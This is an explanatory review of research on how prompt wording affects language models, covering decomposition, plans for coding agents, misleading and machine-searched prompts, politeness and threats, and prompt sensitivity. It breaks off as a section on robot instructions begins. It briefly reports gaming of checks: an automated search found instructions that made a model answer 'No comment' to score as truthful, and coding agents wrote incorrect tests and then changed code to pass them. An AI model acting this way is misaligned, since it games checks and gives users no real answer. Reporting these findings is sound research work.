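Suppose a model splits a question into two parts correctly 95% of the time, answers each part correctly 90% of the time, and combines the answers correctly 95% of the time. Its chance of getting the right final answer is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 73%. Splitting the question would help if the model gets 60% of such questions right when it answers immediately, but hurt if it gets 80% right.

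*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes a case in which a model answered a question correctly when asked directly, but got the intermediate facts wrong when given a correct split written in advance. The paper suggests that the direct answer came from a shortcut. In other cases the model had all the facts but needed the split to combine them.

### Models that already plan

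Plan-and-solve has lost its small advantage on at least one newer model. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared it with "Let's think step by step" on GPT-4o-mini, averaging five runs. Plan-and-solve scored slightly lower on all six tests, including GSM8K (92.1% against 93.5%), harder maths problems (49.4% against 50.1%) and a programming test (84.5% against 86.2%). They suggest that both prompts do well on GSM8K because the model had already learned similar patterns in later training.

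Splitting still helped when a task had parts that the model could do independently. In one test, the model writes a story that includes the answers to several trivia questions. With five questions, planning the task and then doing its parts in separate runs scored 64.3%, compared with 49.6% for "Let's think step by step". Across the tests, this approach used roughly four times as many tokens as the single-prompt methods. Software managed the separate runs, so the gain can't be credited to a phrase.

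For reasoning models, the best amount of splitting may depend on the problem's difficulty. *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts* (2026) tested a system that estimates a problem's difficulty before deciding how far to divide it. On three small reasoning models, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points and token use fell.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as editing files, and sees the result of each. An agent can reason before every action without planning ahead. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that choosing the step that looked best at the time became less accurate as tasks got longer. Methods that checked where each option would lead lost accuracy more slowly. But agents don't necessarily need to replan at every step. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a study of well-defined data tasks in which agents made a full plan and revised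 it only when necessary. They were as accurate as agents that reasoned before each action, and used a third to a half of the tokens.

The largest test of imposed plans is *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026). The team analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported faults in real software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code and check the fix. The team removed or altered this plan and compared GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model.

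All four models fixed fewer faults without a plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much of the standard plan without being told to. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, especially R1, even though they followed the plan less closely than the other two when given one.

An incomplete plan was generally worse than no plan. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often wrote a test to reproduce the fault. They did this less often when the plan listed only the other three parts, and they fixed fewer faults. Leaving a part out of a plan can therefore make a model less likely to do something it would have done without a plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because many of its runs with altered plans ended after it repeatedly wrote commands in the wrong format.

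DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan included an extra step, running the software's existing tests at the start, perhaps because the long test output distracted it from the fault. Each model also failed with the standard plan on 11 to 34 faults that it fixed without a plan, though many of these differences came from random variation between runs. In the cases that the team inspected, the model followed the instruction to reproduce the fault but wrote an incorrect test, then kept changing the code to pass it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the fault. The faults came from a public benchmark, so the model may have seen the solution in training.

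Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. As a run gets longer, error messages and file contents accumulate after the original instructions, which may weaken the instructions' effect.

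## Misleading phrases, machine-found phrases, tips and threats

Most of the cues described so far make sense as requests, but some results do not fit well with the idea that cues work because of their meaning. T5 learned to respond to the prefix "cola sentence:", which does not read as an instruction, and "First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step." If cues do work because of their meaning, a phrase that asks for the wrong thing should make results worse, and a nonsense phrase should have no effect.

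### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet", so the right answer is "no". Instructive templates put a suitable question, such as "Are we justified in saying that", between the two sentences. Others used the wrong question, an unrelated remark or nothing.

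The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million weights, to the largest GPT-3, and included several sizes of T5 and T0. T0's instruction tuning did not include this task. In three of the eleven set-ups, the prompt contained only the template and the two sentences. In the rest, GPT-3's prompt also included 16 solved examples, and the smaller models were trained further on 4 to 256 examples. The table shows the number of set-ups in which the instructive templates did significantly better than each of the other kinds.

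| Kind of template | Example of the inserted text | Instructive templates did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading, similar task | "Can that be paraphrased as" | 5 of 11 |
| Misleading, unrelated task | "is this a sports news?" | 5 of 11 |
| Irrelevant | "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds…" | 2 of 11 |
| Empty | Nothing | 10 of 11 |

The lack of a significant difference does not prove that two templates are equally good, but Webson and Pavlick stress that the gaps were also very small. In the oddest case, T0++ with no solved examples scored 78% with both "Are we justified in saying" and "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences in the dataset are grammatical, so a model that was judging grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%.

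The templates did affect the models' performance, since an empty one was nearly always worse. Having some text between the sentences apparently helped the models treat them as a pair to compare, whatever the text meant. T0++ with no examples was also the only set-up in which the instructive templates beat all four other kinds, which hints that more instruction tuning makes a template's meaning matter more.

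The words allowed as answers mattered more than the question did. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when "no" stood for "it follows" and "yes" for "it doesn't" than when the two words had their usual meanings. T0 often did far better with a misleading question answered by "yes" or "no" than with a proper question answered by "cat" or "dog". Sensitivity to meaning doesn't seem to fully explain these results, because the models learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", which also suit the task.

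### The same test on people

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving people the same kinds of prompt, without practice or feedback. For the misleading prompts, they chose sentence pairs for which the question in the prompt and the question of whether the second sentence follows from the first had opposite answers. In one pair, the first sentence said that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the second called the female a buck. The two sentences share many words, but the second does not follow from the first, so a "yes" to a question about similar words showed that the person had answered the question as written.

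People generally answered that question. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge whether the second sentence followed from the first, whatever the question in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4's results were closer to people's but varied widely between prompts. When the question was whether two sentences had the same meaning, both GPT-4 and T0++ ignored it on every item.

With irrelevant remarks, however, people also fell back on judging whether the second sentence followed from the first. On a prompt containing a complaint about inflections in Middle English, people scored 79%, T0++ and Flan-T5 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. In the earlier paper, Webson and Pavlick had found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with that prompt, though the 2023 team used easier sentences. Two sentences and a choice of "yes" or "no" are evidently enough to suggest the task to a person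 or a model, so a model's success with an irrelevant phrase is weak evidence that it doesn't understand what prompts mean.

Misleading instructions are the better test, and newer models can still fail it, as the smaller Qwen3.5 models did in Farajidizaji and Raina's experiments.

### Phrases found by search

When a computer searches for the best-scoring prompt, the wording it finds may be meaningless. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) automated the writing of fill-in-the-blank prompts that test a model's factual knowledge. They noted that a model might fail to complete "Obama is a _ by profession" but succeed with "Obama worked as a _". By collecting and paraphrasing prompts and combining the answers, they raised accuracy on the LAMA benchmark from 31.1% to 39.6%. They treat any score as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge, since a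 better prompt might always exist.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that the prompt be readable. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two small models trained to fill in missing words. The search starts with a row of blank tokens next to the input and improves them one at a time. For each word w in the vocabulary, it estimates how much putting w in a given position would help:

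estimated benefit of w = e(w) · ∇ log P(right answer | prompt)

Here e(w) is the list of numbers that represents the word w inside the model. The gradient, ∇, measures how the log-probability of the right answer responds to small changes in the numbers at that position. The dot multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. The software tries the 10 to 100 most promising words, keeps the best and repeats. It then returns the string that did best on separate examples.

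For judging whether a film review was positive, the best string AutoPrompt found for RoBERTa was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank to fill in. RoBERTa scored 91.4% with AutoPrompt and 85.2% with the hand-written "this movie was". BERT's score rose from 63.2% with the hand-written prompt to 82.3% with AutoPrompt. The string may not account for all of the improvement, because AutoPrompt also chose which words in the blank would count as positive or negative. Allowing three words for each instead of one added about 10 points for RoBERTa, more than its 6.2-point gain over the hand-written prompt.

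AutoPrompt raised BERT's score on LAMA to 43.3%. Its strings for facts look like nonsense but are often on topic. It used "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive" to find out which position an athlete plays. The biggest gains came where the hand-written prompt was vague. BERT predicted the right genre for 0.75% of musicians with the prompt "X plays Y music", and for 55.42% with a machine-found string. However, the search had used up to 1,000 known facts of each type, and Shin and colleagues warn that their strings often just made the most common answer more likely. A string that makes "jazz" a likely answer for every musician would score well without retrieving any facts about particular musicians.

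Shin and colleagues ran a separate search for each model, and RoBERTa's strings contained more irrelevant words than BERT's. Each score measures how well a string works on the model used to find it and doesn't indicate how well it would work on another.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, a method that searches among readable phrases instead. A language model receives a few inputs with the right outputs and proposes instructions that could have led from one to the other. The software tests each proposal on a small sample, drops the weak ones, tests the rest on more examples and keeps the best. APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks in the comparison.

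To improve on "Let's think step by step", Zhou and colleagues collected correct solutions that text-davinci-002 had written after that phrase. They then searched for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made those solutions as likely as possible. The best one starts "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ends with a clause about being sure of the right answer. With it, the same model scored 82.0% on MultiArith, 3.3 points more than with the original phrase, and 43.0% on GSM8K, 2.3 points more. The MultiArith gain amounts to about 20 of 600 problems and is small compared with the 61 points that the original phrase had added. The search rewarded phrases that suited the original's own solutions, so a close paraphrase was a likely result.

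An automated search can also find instructions that score well without producing useful answers. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded truthful answers, APE found instructions that led the model to reply "No comment", which is never false but doesn't answer the question.

OPRO, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, gives a model earlier phrases with their scores and prompts it to write a better one. The best-known phrase it produced is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which beat "Let's think step by step" on GSM8K with Google's PaLM 2. Language models can't breathe, so the first half can't work as a literal instruction. It might work by association, if people write such things before patient explanations. Because the second half closely resembles the older phrase, researchers would need to test the new one without "Take a deep breath" to learn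 whether those words add anything.

### Politeness, tips and threats

Popular advice on prompting includes saying "please", being rude, offering a tip and making threats. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school tested politeness by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 doctoral-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with every prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

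GPT-4o's success rate on a single question could depend heavily on which of the two prompts was used. The rates differed by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole set of questions, the two prompts performed about equally. The team compared them on each model by three standards of success, and only one of the six comparisons showed a significant difference. In that comparison, GPT-4o mini got about 7% more of the questions right in most of its attempts with "Please".

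Averages barely move because the gains and losses cancel. Meincke and colleagues list the ten largest differences in each direction for GPT-4o, and together those twenty questions shift the average by only 0.4 points. If a phrase moves each question by about s points, up or down at random, the average over N questions typically moves by

s / √N

With shifts of 15 points and 198 questions, that is about 1 point.

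Large swings on single questions probably happen where two answers are almost tied. The software was set to take the most probable token each time, so if the model gives a wrong option 51% and the right one 49%, a phrase that shifts two points between them can turn a question the model nearly always misses into one it nearly always gets right. Users can't take advantage of this unless they already know which phrase suits which question. In a later Wharton report from the same year, tips and threats generally made no significant difference to average scores either.

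In a widely reported study, *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) of Pennsylvania State University asked GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite prompts to 84.8% with very rude ones, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out." That gap, equal to two questions, was statistically significant over ten runs, but repeating the same 50 questions cannot show whether the effect would hold for others.

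The gap between tones soon shrank on the original questions too. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), a longer paper with the same main title, repeated the test and found accuracy of 82.2% for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones. It also tested four models on 570 questions from MMLU, adding flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) reused the 570 questions with new wordings for each tone and an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the tones with the highest and lowest accuracy, in per cent.

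| Model | Best, May 2026 | Worst, May 2026 | Best, July 2026 | Worst, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 81.3 | Threatening, 79.3 | Rude, 89.0 | Neutral, 87.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | Neutral, 82.4 | Threatening, 71.2 | Very rude, 87.0 | Polite, 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.7 | Neutral, 89.4 | Neutral, 90.1 | Rude, 87.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 73.0 | Flattering, 60.5 | Neutral, 88.3 | Rude, 85.3 |

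No tone is consistently best. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the neutral prompts went from best to worst or the reverse. In May, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, and with flattery Flash Lite scored more than 12 points below its best. Both gaps had nearly vanished by July. Written reasoning may have made the answers less sensitive to tone, though the new wordings could also explain the change. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches a model between modes of reasoning, but they call this speculative.

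Another study, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), found that very rude prompts generally scored slightly lower than neutral or very polite ones across six subjects. The differences were significant only for the GPT and Llama models on a few humanities tasks, such as philosophy and professional law, and mostly disappeared when the subjects were pooled.

The July study mainly found that answer length varied with the prompt's tone, which affects cost because developers usually pay for each token a model writes. Flash Lite averaged 1,222 tokens per answer with the neutral prompt and 2,195 with the polite one. This is an increase of 80%, though Kumar and Dobariya report the difference as 44.3% because they measure it against the longer answers. For the other three models, the shortest answers were 13% to 23% shorter than the longest.

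However, the token savings may come from instructions to be brief rather than from tone. The rude prompt includes an instruction not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one forbids "useless commentary". Even the neutral prompt asks for "the single letter" of the correct option, while the polite one asks the model to evaluate the question carefully. A polite request for a short answer might save just as many tokens.

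In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, a *Fortune* article from November 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Kumar as saying that rude and threatening language gets shorter responses and polite language gets longer ones. The results for the two OpenAI models fit this. But Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote its longest answers after threats, and Flash Lite's answers were 35% longer with the rude prompt than with the neutral one.

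Gains partly offset losses here as well. Flash Lite missed 25 questions with the rude prompt that it got right with the neutral one, but its total fell by only 17, so it must have got about eight others right only with the rude prompt. In one physics problem, about a launch from a moving truck, the model answered the rude prompt in 435 tokens, using a standard formula that ignored the truck's speed. With the neutral prompt, it wrote a full derivation of 10,358 tokens and got the answer right.

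### Meaning or learned association

If a model responds to what a phrase means, paraphrases should have similar effects, misleading phrases should push answers in the direction they suggest, and a good phrase should work on many models. If the model has instead only learned which words tend to come before which kinds of text, exact wording should matter a great deal, odd strings could work, and a phrase that succeeds on one model might fail on another with different training data.

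The association reading also suggests that familiar wording should do better. Gonen and colleagues (2022) linked a prompt's success to its perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Perplexity measures how improbable a prompt's wording is to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. More familiar wording has a lower perplexity, and Gonen and colleagues propose that such prompts tend to work better. Dobariya and Kumar mention this as a possible line of inquiry for the effects of tone, but they also cite work from 2023 that found no correlation between a model's accuracy and measures of how similar a task is to the model's training data. AutoPrompt's strings are also hard to reconcile with the idea, because they outperform plain English even though hardly anyone would write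 them. Familiarity may help people choose between natural phrases without being the reason a phrase works.

The best evidence that a phrase's meaning matters comes from the direction of its effect. For instance, Kojima and colleagues tried misleading phrases and found that they brought almost none of the gain of "Let's think step by step", even when they contained those words. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave three small open models prompts that emphasised support, contradiction or uncertainty. The prompts changed the models' judgments and the evidence they selected, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the effects differ in semantic direction as well as in size.

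The two readings are less opposed than they seem, because a model trained on text has to learn what words mean from how people use them. A model that had learned only a coarse association, such as "two sentences and a question call for a comparison", would do as well with "Is that grammatically correct?" as with the proper question. A model that had learned a finer association would distinguish the two questions. If models learn finer associations as they grow and receive more instruction tuning, they should behave more as the meaning reading predicts. The larger Qwen3.5 models do, and GPT-4 does less consistently. But meaning cannot explain why GPT-4o answers the same physics question differently when the prompt says "Please" than when it says "I order you to".

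## One request in many wordings: how far results move

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. In Meincke and colleagues' politeness test, GPT-4o's success rate on some individual questions changed by more than 60 points, while its average score hardly changed. Other researchers have tried far more versions of the same request, varying the layout as well as the words. The changes they report range from under one point to nearly 100, partly because they measured different things.

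### Changes of layout

The best-known early result concerns changes that a human reader would barely notice. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the instruction and the solved examples the same and varied only the format: punctuation, spacing, capital letters in labels such as "Answer", and the numbering of options. They tested LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they calculated the spread:

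spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest gap on LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. These figures are lower bounds, because trying more formats can widen a spread but never narrow it. When the team searched among 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 and the maximum was 56.2.

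One small change to a prompt's formatting could change accuracy a lot. One task was to classify the stereotype in a short passage as being about gender, profession, race or religion. The smallest LLaMA-2 model scored 4.3% with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would score 25%, so with the colons the model was probably choosing the same wrong type repeatedly. On another task, changing "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

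Sclar and colleagues found no easy way to predict which format would do well. When they made two small changes to a format, one after the other, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected by chance. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of format could decide which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time.

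### Paraphrases

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instruction itself. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. They recommend that developers average a model's scores over many wordings to measure its robustness. For someone choosing a model for a particular product, they recommend comparing the score each model gets with its own best wording, since the product will use only one wording.

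In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), Cao and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of a set of open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots. An evaluator model estimated how likely each answer was to beat a reference model's answer. They took the best and worst results among the eleven versions of each request, including the original, and averaged each over all requests. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the worst versions averaged a 9.38% chance of winning, and the best averaged 45.48 percentage points more. Results varied more across wordings for this model than for the Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights (standard deviations of 0.156 and 0.133), although the larger model had the higher average.

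Cao and colleagues' gap of 45 points is not comparable with Sclar and colleagues' gap of 76. Sclar and colleagues applied each format to a whole task, so a developer could close the gap by switching to a better format. Cao and colleagues picked the best wording separately for each request after seeing the results, which no user can do.

A gap of this kind can also come from luck. Suppose every wording had an independent 50% chance of success on every request. With eleven wordings, nearly every request would have at least one success and at least one failure. The average gap would be close to 100 points, even though no wording was better than any other.

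### Larger collections of prompts

*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) varied five features of multiple-choice prompts together. The prompts used 13 phrasings of the instruction, 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators between options, 6 orders for the options, and either zero or five solved examples. This gives 13 × 6 × 7 × 6 × 2 = 6,552 versions of each question. The team gave 7,800 questions from 78 datasets to five small open models and published more than 250 million outputs.

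On HellaSwag, the accuracy of OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, ranged from 1% to 99%. Much of that range may come from the order of the answer options rather than the wording. One of the six orders always puts the correct option first. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with one that put the correct option last. When Habba and colleagues isolated the effect of phrasing by averaging over the other four features, Mistral's accuracy differed by only 8 points between phrasings.

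Solved examples in the prompt made scores more consistent, but scores still varied by more than 20 points on many datasets. Models also got some questions right in every version and others wrong in every version. Habba and colleagues propose defining an inherently hard question as one that a model gets wrong in every version. Failing thousands of versions is much better evidence of a missing skill than failing one, but every version here was multiple-choice, and a model might do better if it could answer freely.

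*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent analysis of free-form answers. (This is a different Xie and Liang from the pair who worked on the Bayesian account of few-shot prompts.) The study used 12,000 complex instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and calculation. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each one ten times: two paraphrases, two versions with irrelevant background, two in another style, two with vaguer terms and two with typing errors. Including the originals, that made 132,000 prompts. Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

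Instructions with a high average score across the eleven versions also tended to have steady scores. The line of best fit was

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

A line relating each instruction's average score to the standard deviation of its scores accounts for 70% of the variation in averages. On that line, a standard deviation of 5 corresponds to an average of about 88, and a standard deviation of 20 to an average of about 72.

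Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but part of it could be arithmetic. A single bad answer, whatever its cause, lowers the average and raises the standard deviation. For example, ten answers that score 90 and one that scores 24 have an average of 84 and a standard deviation of 19.

The scoring could also exaggerate sensitivity. Grok was instructed to use the whole scale and to give different scores to answers that differed even slightly. It compared every answer with the original instruction, so an answer that suited a deliberately vague version could lose marks for not meeting the original.

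Xie and colleagues then had an automated agent add specialist terms and explicit directions to prompts. On coding tasks, this cut the standard deviation of ROUGE-L by 40.7% and raised Grok's average score from 77.2 to 83.2. On creative writing, the standard deviation of Grok's scores more than halved, but their average fell from 78.9 to 72.6. Some of the extra consistency came from making the request narrower. In one example, the original prompt was a request for a Python function to sort a list, and the improved one specified quicksort.

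### Equal averages, different failures

Two wordings can have the same average score and still fail on different items. Here is an invented test with five items:

| Item | Wording A | Wording B | Gap between wordings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | 0 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | 100 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | 100 |
| 4 | Right | Right | 0 |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 40 |

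Both wordings score 60%, so the best-to-worst spread is zero, but switching from A to B changes the result on two items out of five.

Variance across wordings measures this. For each item, it is the average squared distance of the item's scores from their mean. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, items 2 and 3 each have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the others have a variance of zero. The average over all five items is 0.10. Item 5 lowers this average only because the model always fails it, so some researchers leave out items that the model fails under every wording. Without item 5, the average is 0.125.

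The interaction between wording and item is the part of the sensitivity that no fixed ranking of wordings can explain. One way to measure it compares the spread with the average gap on single items:

interaction share = 1 − (best-to-worst spread ÷ average gap per item)

In the table, the interaction share is 1 − 0/40, or 100%. If A had got item 3 right and B had got it wrong, A would score 80% and B 40%. The spread would then be 40 points, the same as the average gap per item, so the interaction share would be zero. The variance across wordings would still be 0.10, but always using A would fix the problem.

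All these measures depend on scored answers. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) proposes an index that also counts changes in a response's probability, even if the model's final answer stays the same.

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) measured the interaction share of four models from the Llama and Qwen families after further training. It averaged 54% over 11 datasets, which means that the gap between the best and worst templates was, on average, a little under half as large as the gap on single items. The figure is a ratio of gaps and not a share of the variance, although the thesis describes it as 54% of the variability per example.

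Datasets varied widely around the average. On ANLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and WiC (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences), the interaction share was above 70%. On HellaSwag it was only 15%, because a few templates did badly on nearly every item. The share was smaller in the larger model of each family, falling from 57% to 53% for Llama and from 66% to 41% for Qwen.

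A high interaction share can arise without any intelligible reason why certain wordings suit certain items. In the coin-flip example, where every wording had a 50% chance of success, the share would be close to 100%. Near-ties between answers, which probably caused GPT-4o's swings in the politeness test, could have the same effect on a hard dataset. In either case, picking the best overall template leaves much of the sensitivity in place.

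### Training on several wordings

Sanh and colleagues had found that training T0 on more templates usually raised its scores and narrowed their spread. Sadrieh compared several ways of using extra templates in models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. The models trained on 48 datasets, most with several human-written templates, and were tested on 11 datasets with kinds of task absent from training.

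The simplest method was to train on examples in all the templates, mixed in random order. Among the methods that changed only the selection or order of the training examples, this gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. Those three models scored 1.4 to 2.6 ROUGE-L points above the average for training on a single template. However, mixing templates did not reliably reduce the variance on single items.

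In tests on the two smallest models, no choice of a single template matched the random mixture of templates. The best template for one model was also the best for the other on only about 30% of datasets.

Sadrieh traced part of the problem to conflicts during training. Each training example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the model's weights that would make the right answer more likely. The same example produces different gradients in different templates. For 57% of the weights in the smaller Llama model, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so opposing pushes partly cancel, which reduced the gradients' overall size by about a fifth.

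A method called Prompt-TIES settles these conflicts separately for each weight. It first discards the smallest 20% of each template's changes. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. Suppose three templates would change the same weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.5. Ordinary averaging gives about +0.17. Because the total is positive, Prompt-TIES ignores the −0.5 and averages the other two, giving +0.5. A variant called Prompt-DARE discards changes at random instead of the smallest ones.

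On the two smallest models, both methods roughly halved the variance across wordings on items the model could solve with at least one wording. The smaller Llama model lost some accuracy, while the smaller Qwen model became more accurate. The advantage disappeared on the two models with 8 billion weights. Sadrieh had trained those with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights, and suggests that gradients for these weights are harder to combine one weight at a time. Because size and training technique changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

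Two older methods add a second goal to training. One penalises the model when its output probabilities differ between wordings of the same example. This method did best on every measure on the larger Llama model but did badly on both Qwen models. The other trains the model to represent equivalent prompts similarly. On every model, at least one simple arrangement of the training examples did as well as this second method or better.

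More consistent answers were not always more accurate. Sadrieh looked at six cause-and-effect test items on which the smaller Llama model had been least consistent when trained on the random mixture. After Prompt-TIES training, the model gave the same answer with every template on four of the six, but one of those four answers was wrong. Overall scores also still depended on the template. Across the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was 34% of the average score on the larger Llama model and 57% on the smaller one.

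### How much comes from the scoring

Some apparent sensitivity comes from scoring software that fails to recognise a correct answer. Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA scores were earlier evidence that this effect can be large. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same problem explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. For the multiple-choice tests, conventional scoring compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers. For most of the others, software extracted an answer and compared it with the expected one. The researchers then gave the models' written responses to another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether each meant the same as the correct answer.

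The change in scoring greatly reduced the variation in Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With conventional scoring, the accuracy of this open model, which has 9 billion weights, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with its average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean the same ranking every time.

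The MATH benchmark also supports their explanation. Its conventional scoring software can recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, and both methods showed little sensitivity to prompt wording there. An AI judge therefore isn't essential, as long as the scorer accepts correct answers in different forms.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers one model gave under each of the 12 templates to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. The table shows how often a question got the same result, right or wrong, under all 12.

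| Benchmark | Model | Same result with all 12 templates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66 |
| MATH (competition maths) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88 |

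Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But on GPQA Diamond, at least one template changed the result for almost half the questions. Even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average hardly moved, this happened for one question in seven. Consistent failures also count as agreement, so high agreement on a hard test can partly reflect questions the model always gets wrong.

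Earlier data also suggest that scoring explains only part of the effect. Sclar and colleagues scored the same small format changes in two ways. They found that 24% of the changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points when the output had to begin with the expected answer, compared with 11% when they scored by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers. Cao and colleagues used an evaluator model from the start and still found large gaps between wordings of a single request.

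Comparing answer probabilities made Gemma-2 look more sensitive, but in Sadrieh's experiments it gave smaller gaps between templates than scoring the text the model wrote. Sadrieh concludes that comparing probabilities can hide sensitivity, because a model may rank the right option first and yet write something else.

For newer models, the evidence on averages generally supports Hua and colleagues. In the July 2026 test of tone, for instance, average scores differed little between tones, although some gaps in the May test were larger. Better scoring therefore removes much of the variation in averages, but a model can still get a particular question right with one wording and wrong with another.

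### Gene lists

Repeating a prompt does not show how much its wording affects the results. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 to choose the 20 most promising genes from a table of 127. For each gene, the table included the difference in activity between two kinds of tissue sample and the statistical evidence for that difference. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at a setting that makes models choose the most probable token, and the lists barely changed between runs.

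Riasat then compared the lists from two prompts by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. The score was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude. With lists of 20, that means 17 shared genes for GPT-5.2, three for Gemini and all 20 for Claude.

Riasat describes the prompts as semantically similar, but their ranking criteria differ. One combines the size of the difference with the statistical evidence, while the other ranks mainly by size and uses the evidence only to break ties. A careful analyst could reasonably produce a different list for each prompt, so Gemini's low overlap is not necessarily worse than Claude's perfect overlap. With another ranking prompt, Claude named 20 genes in each run that were not in the table. The experiment is good evidence that a stable answer can be wrong, but weak evidence about the effect of rewording alone.

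### Instructions to robots

Robot-control models provide a clearer test, because the outcome is a physical action, which can be scored without matching text. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) studied two such models, π0 and π0.5, in a simulator that checked whether the robot had done the task.

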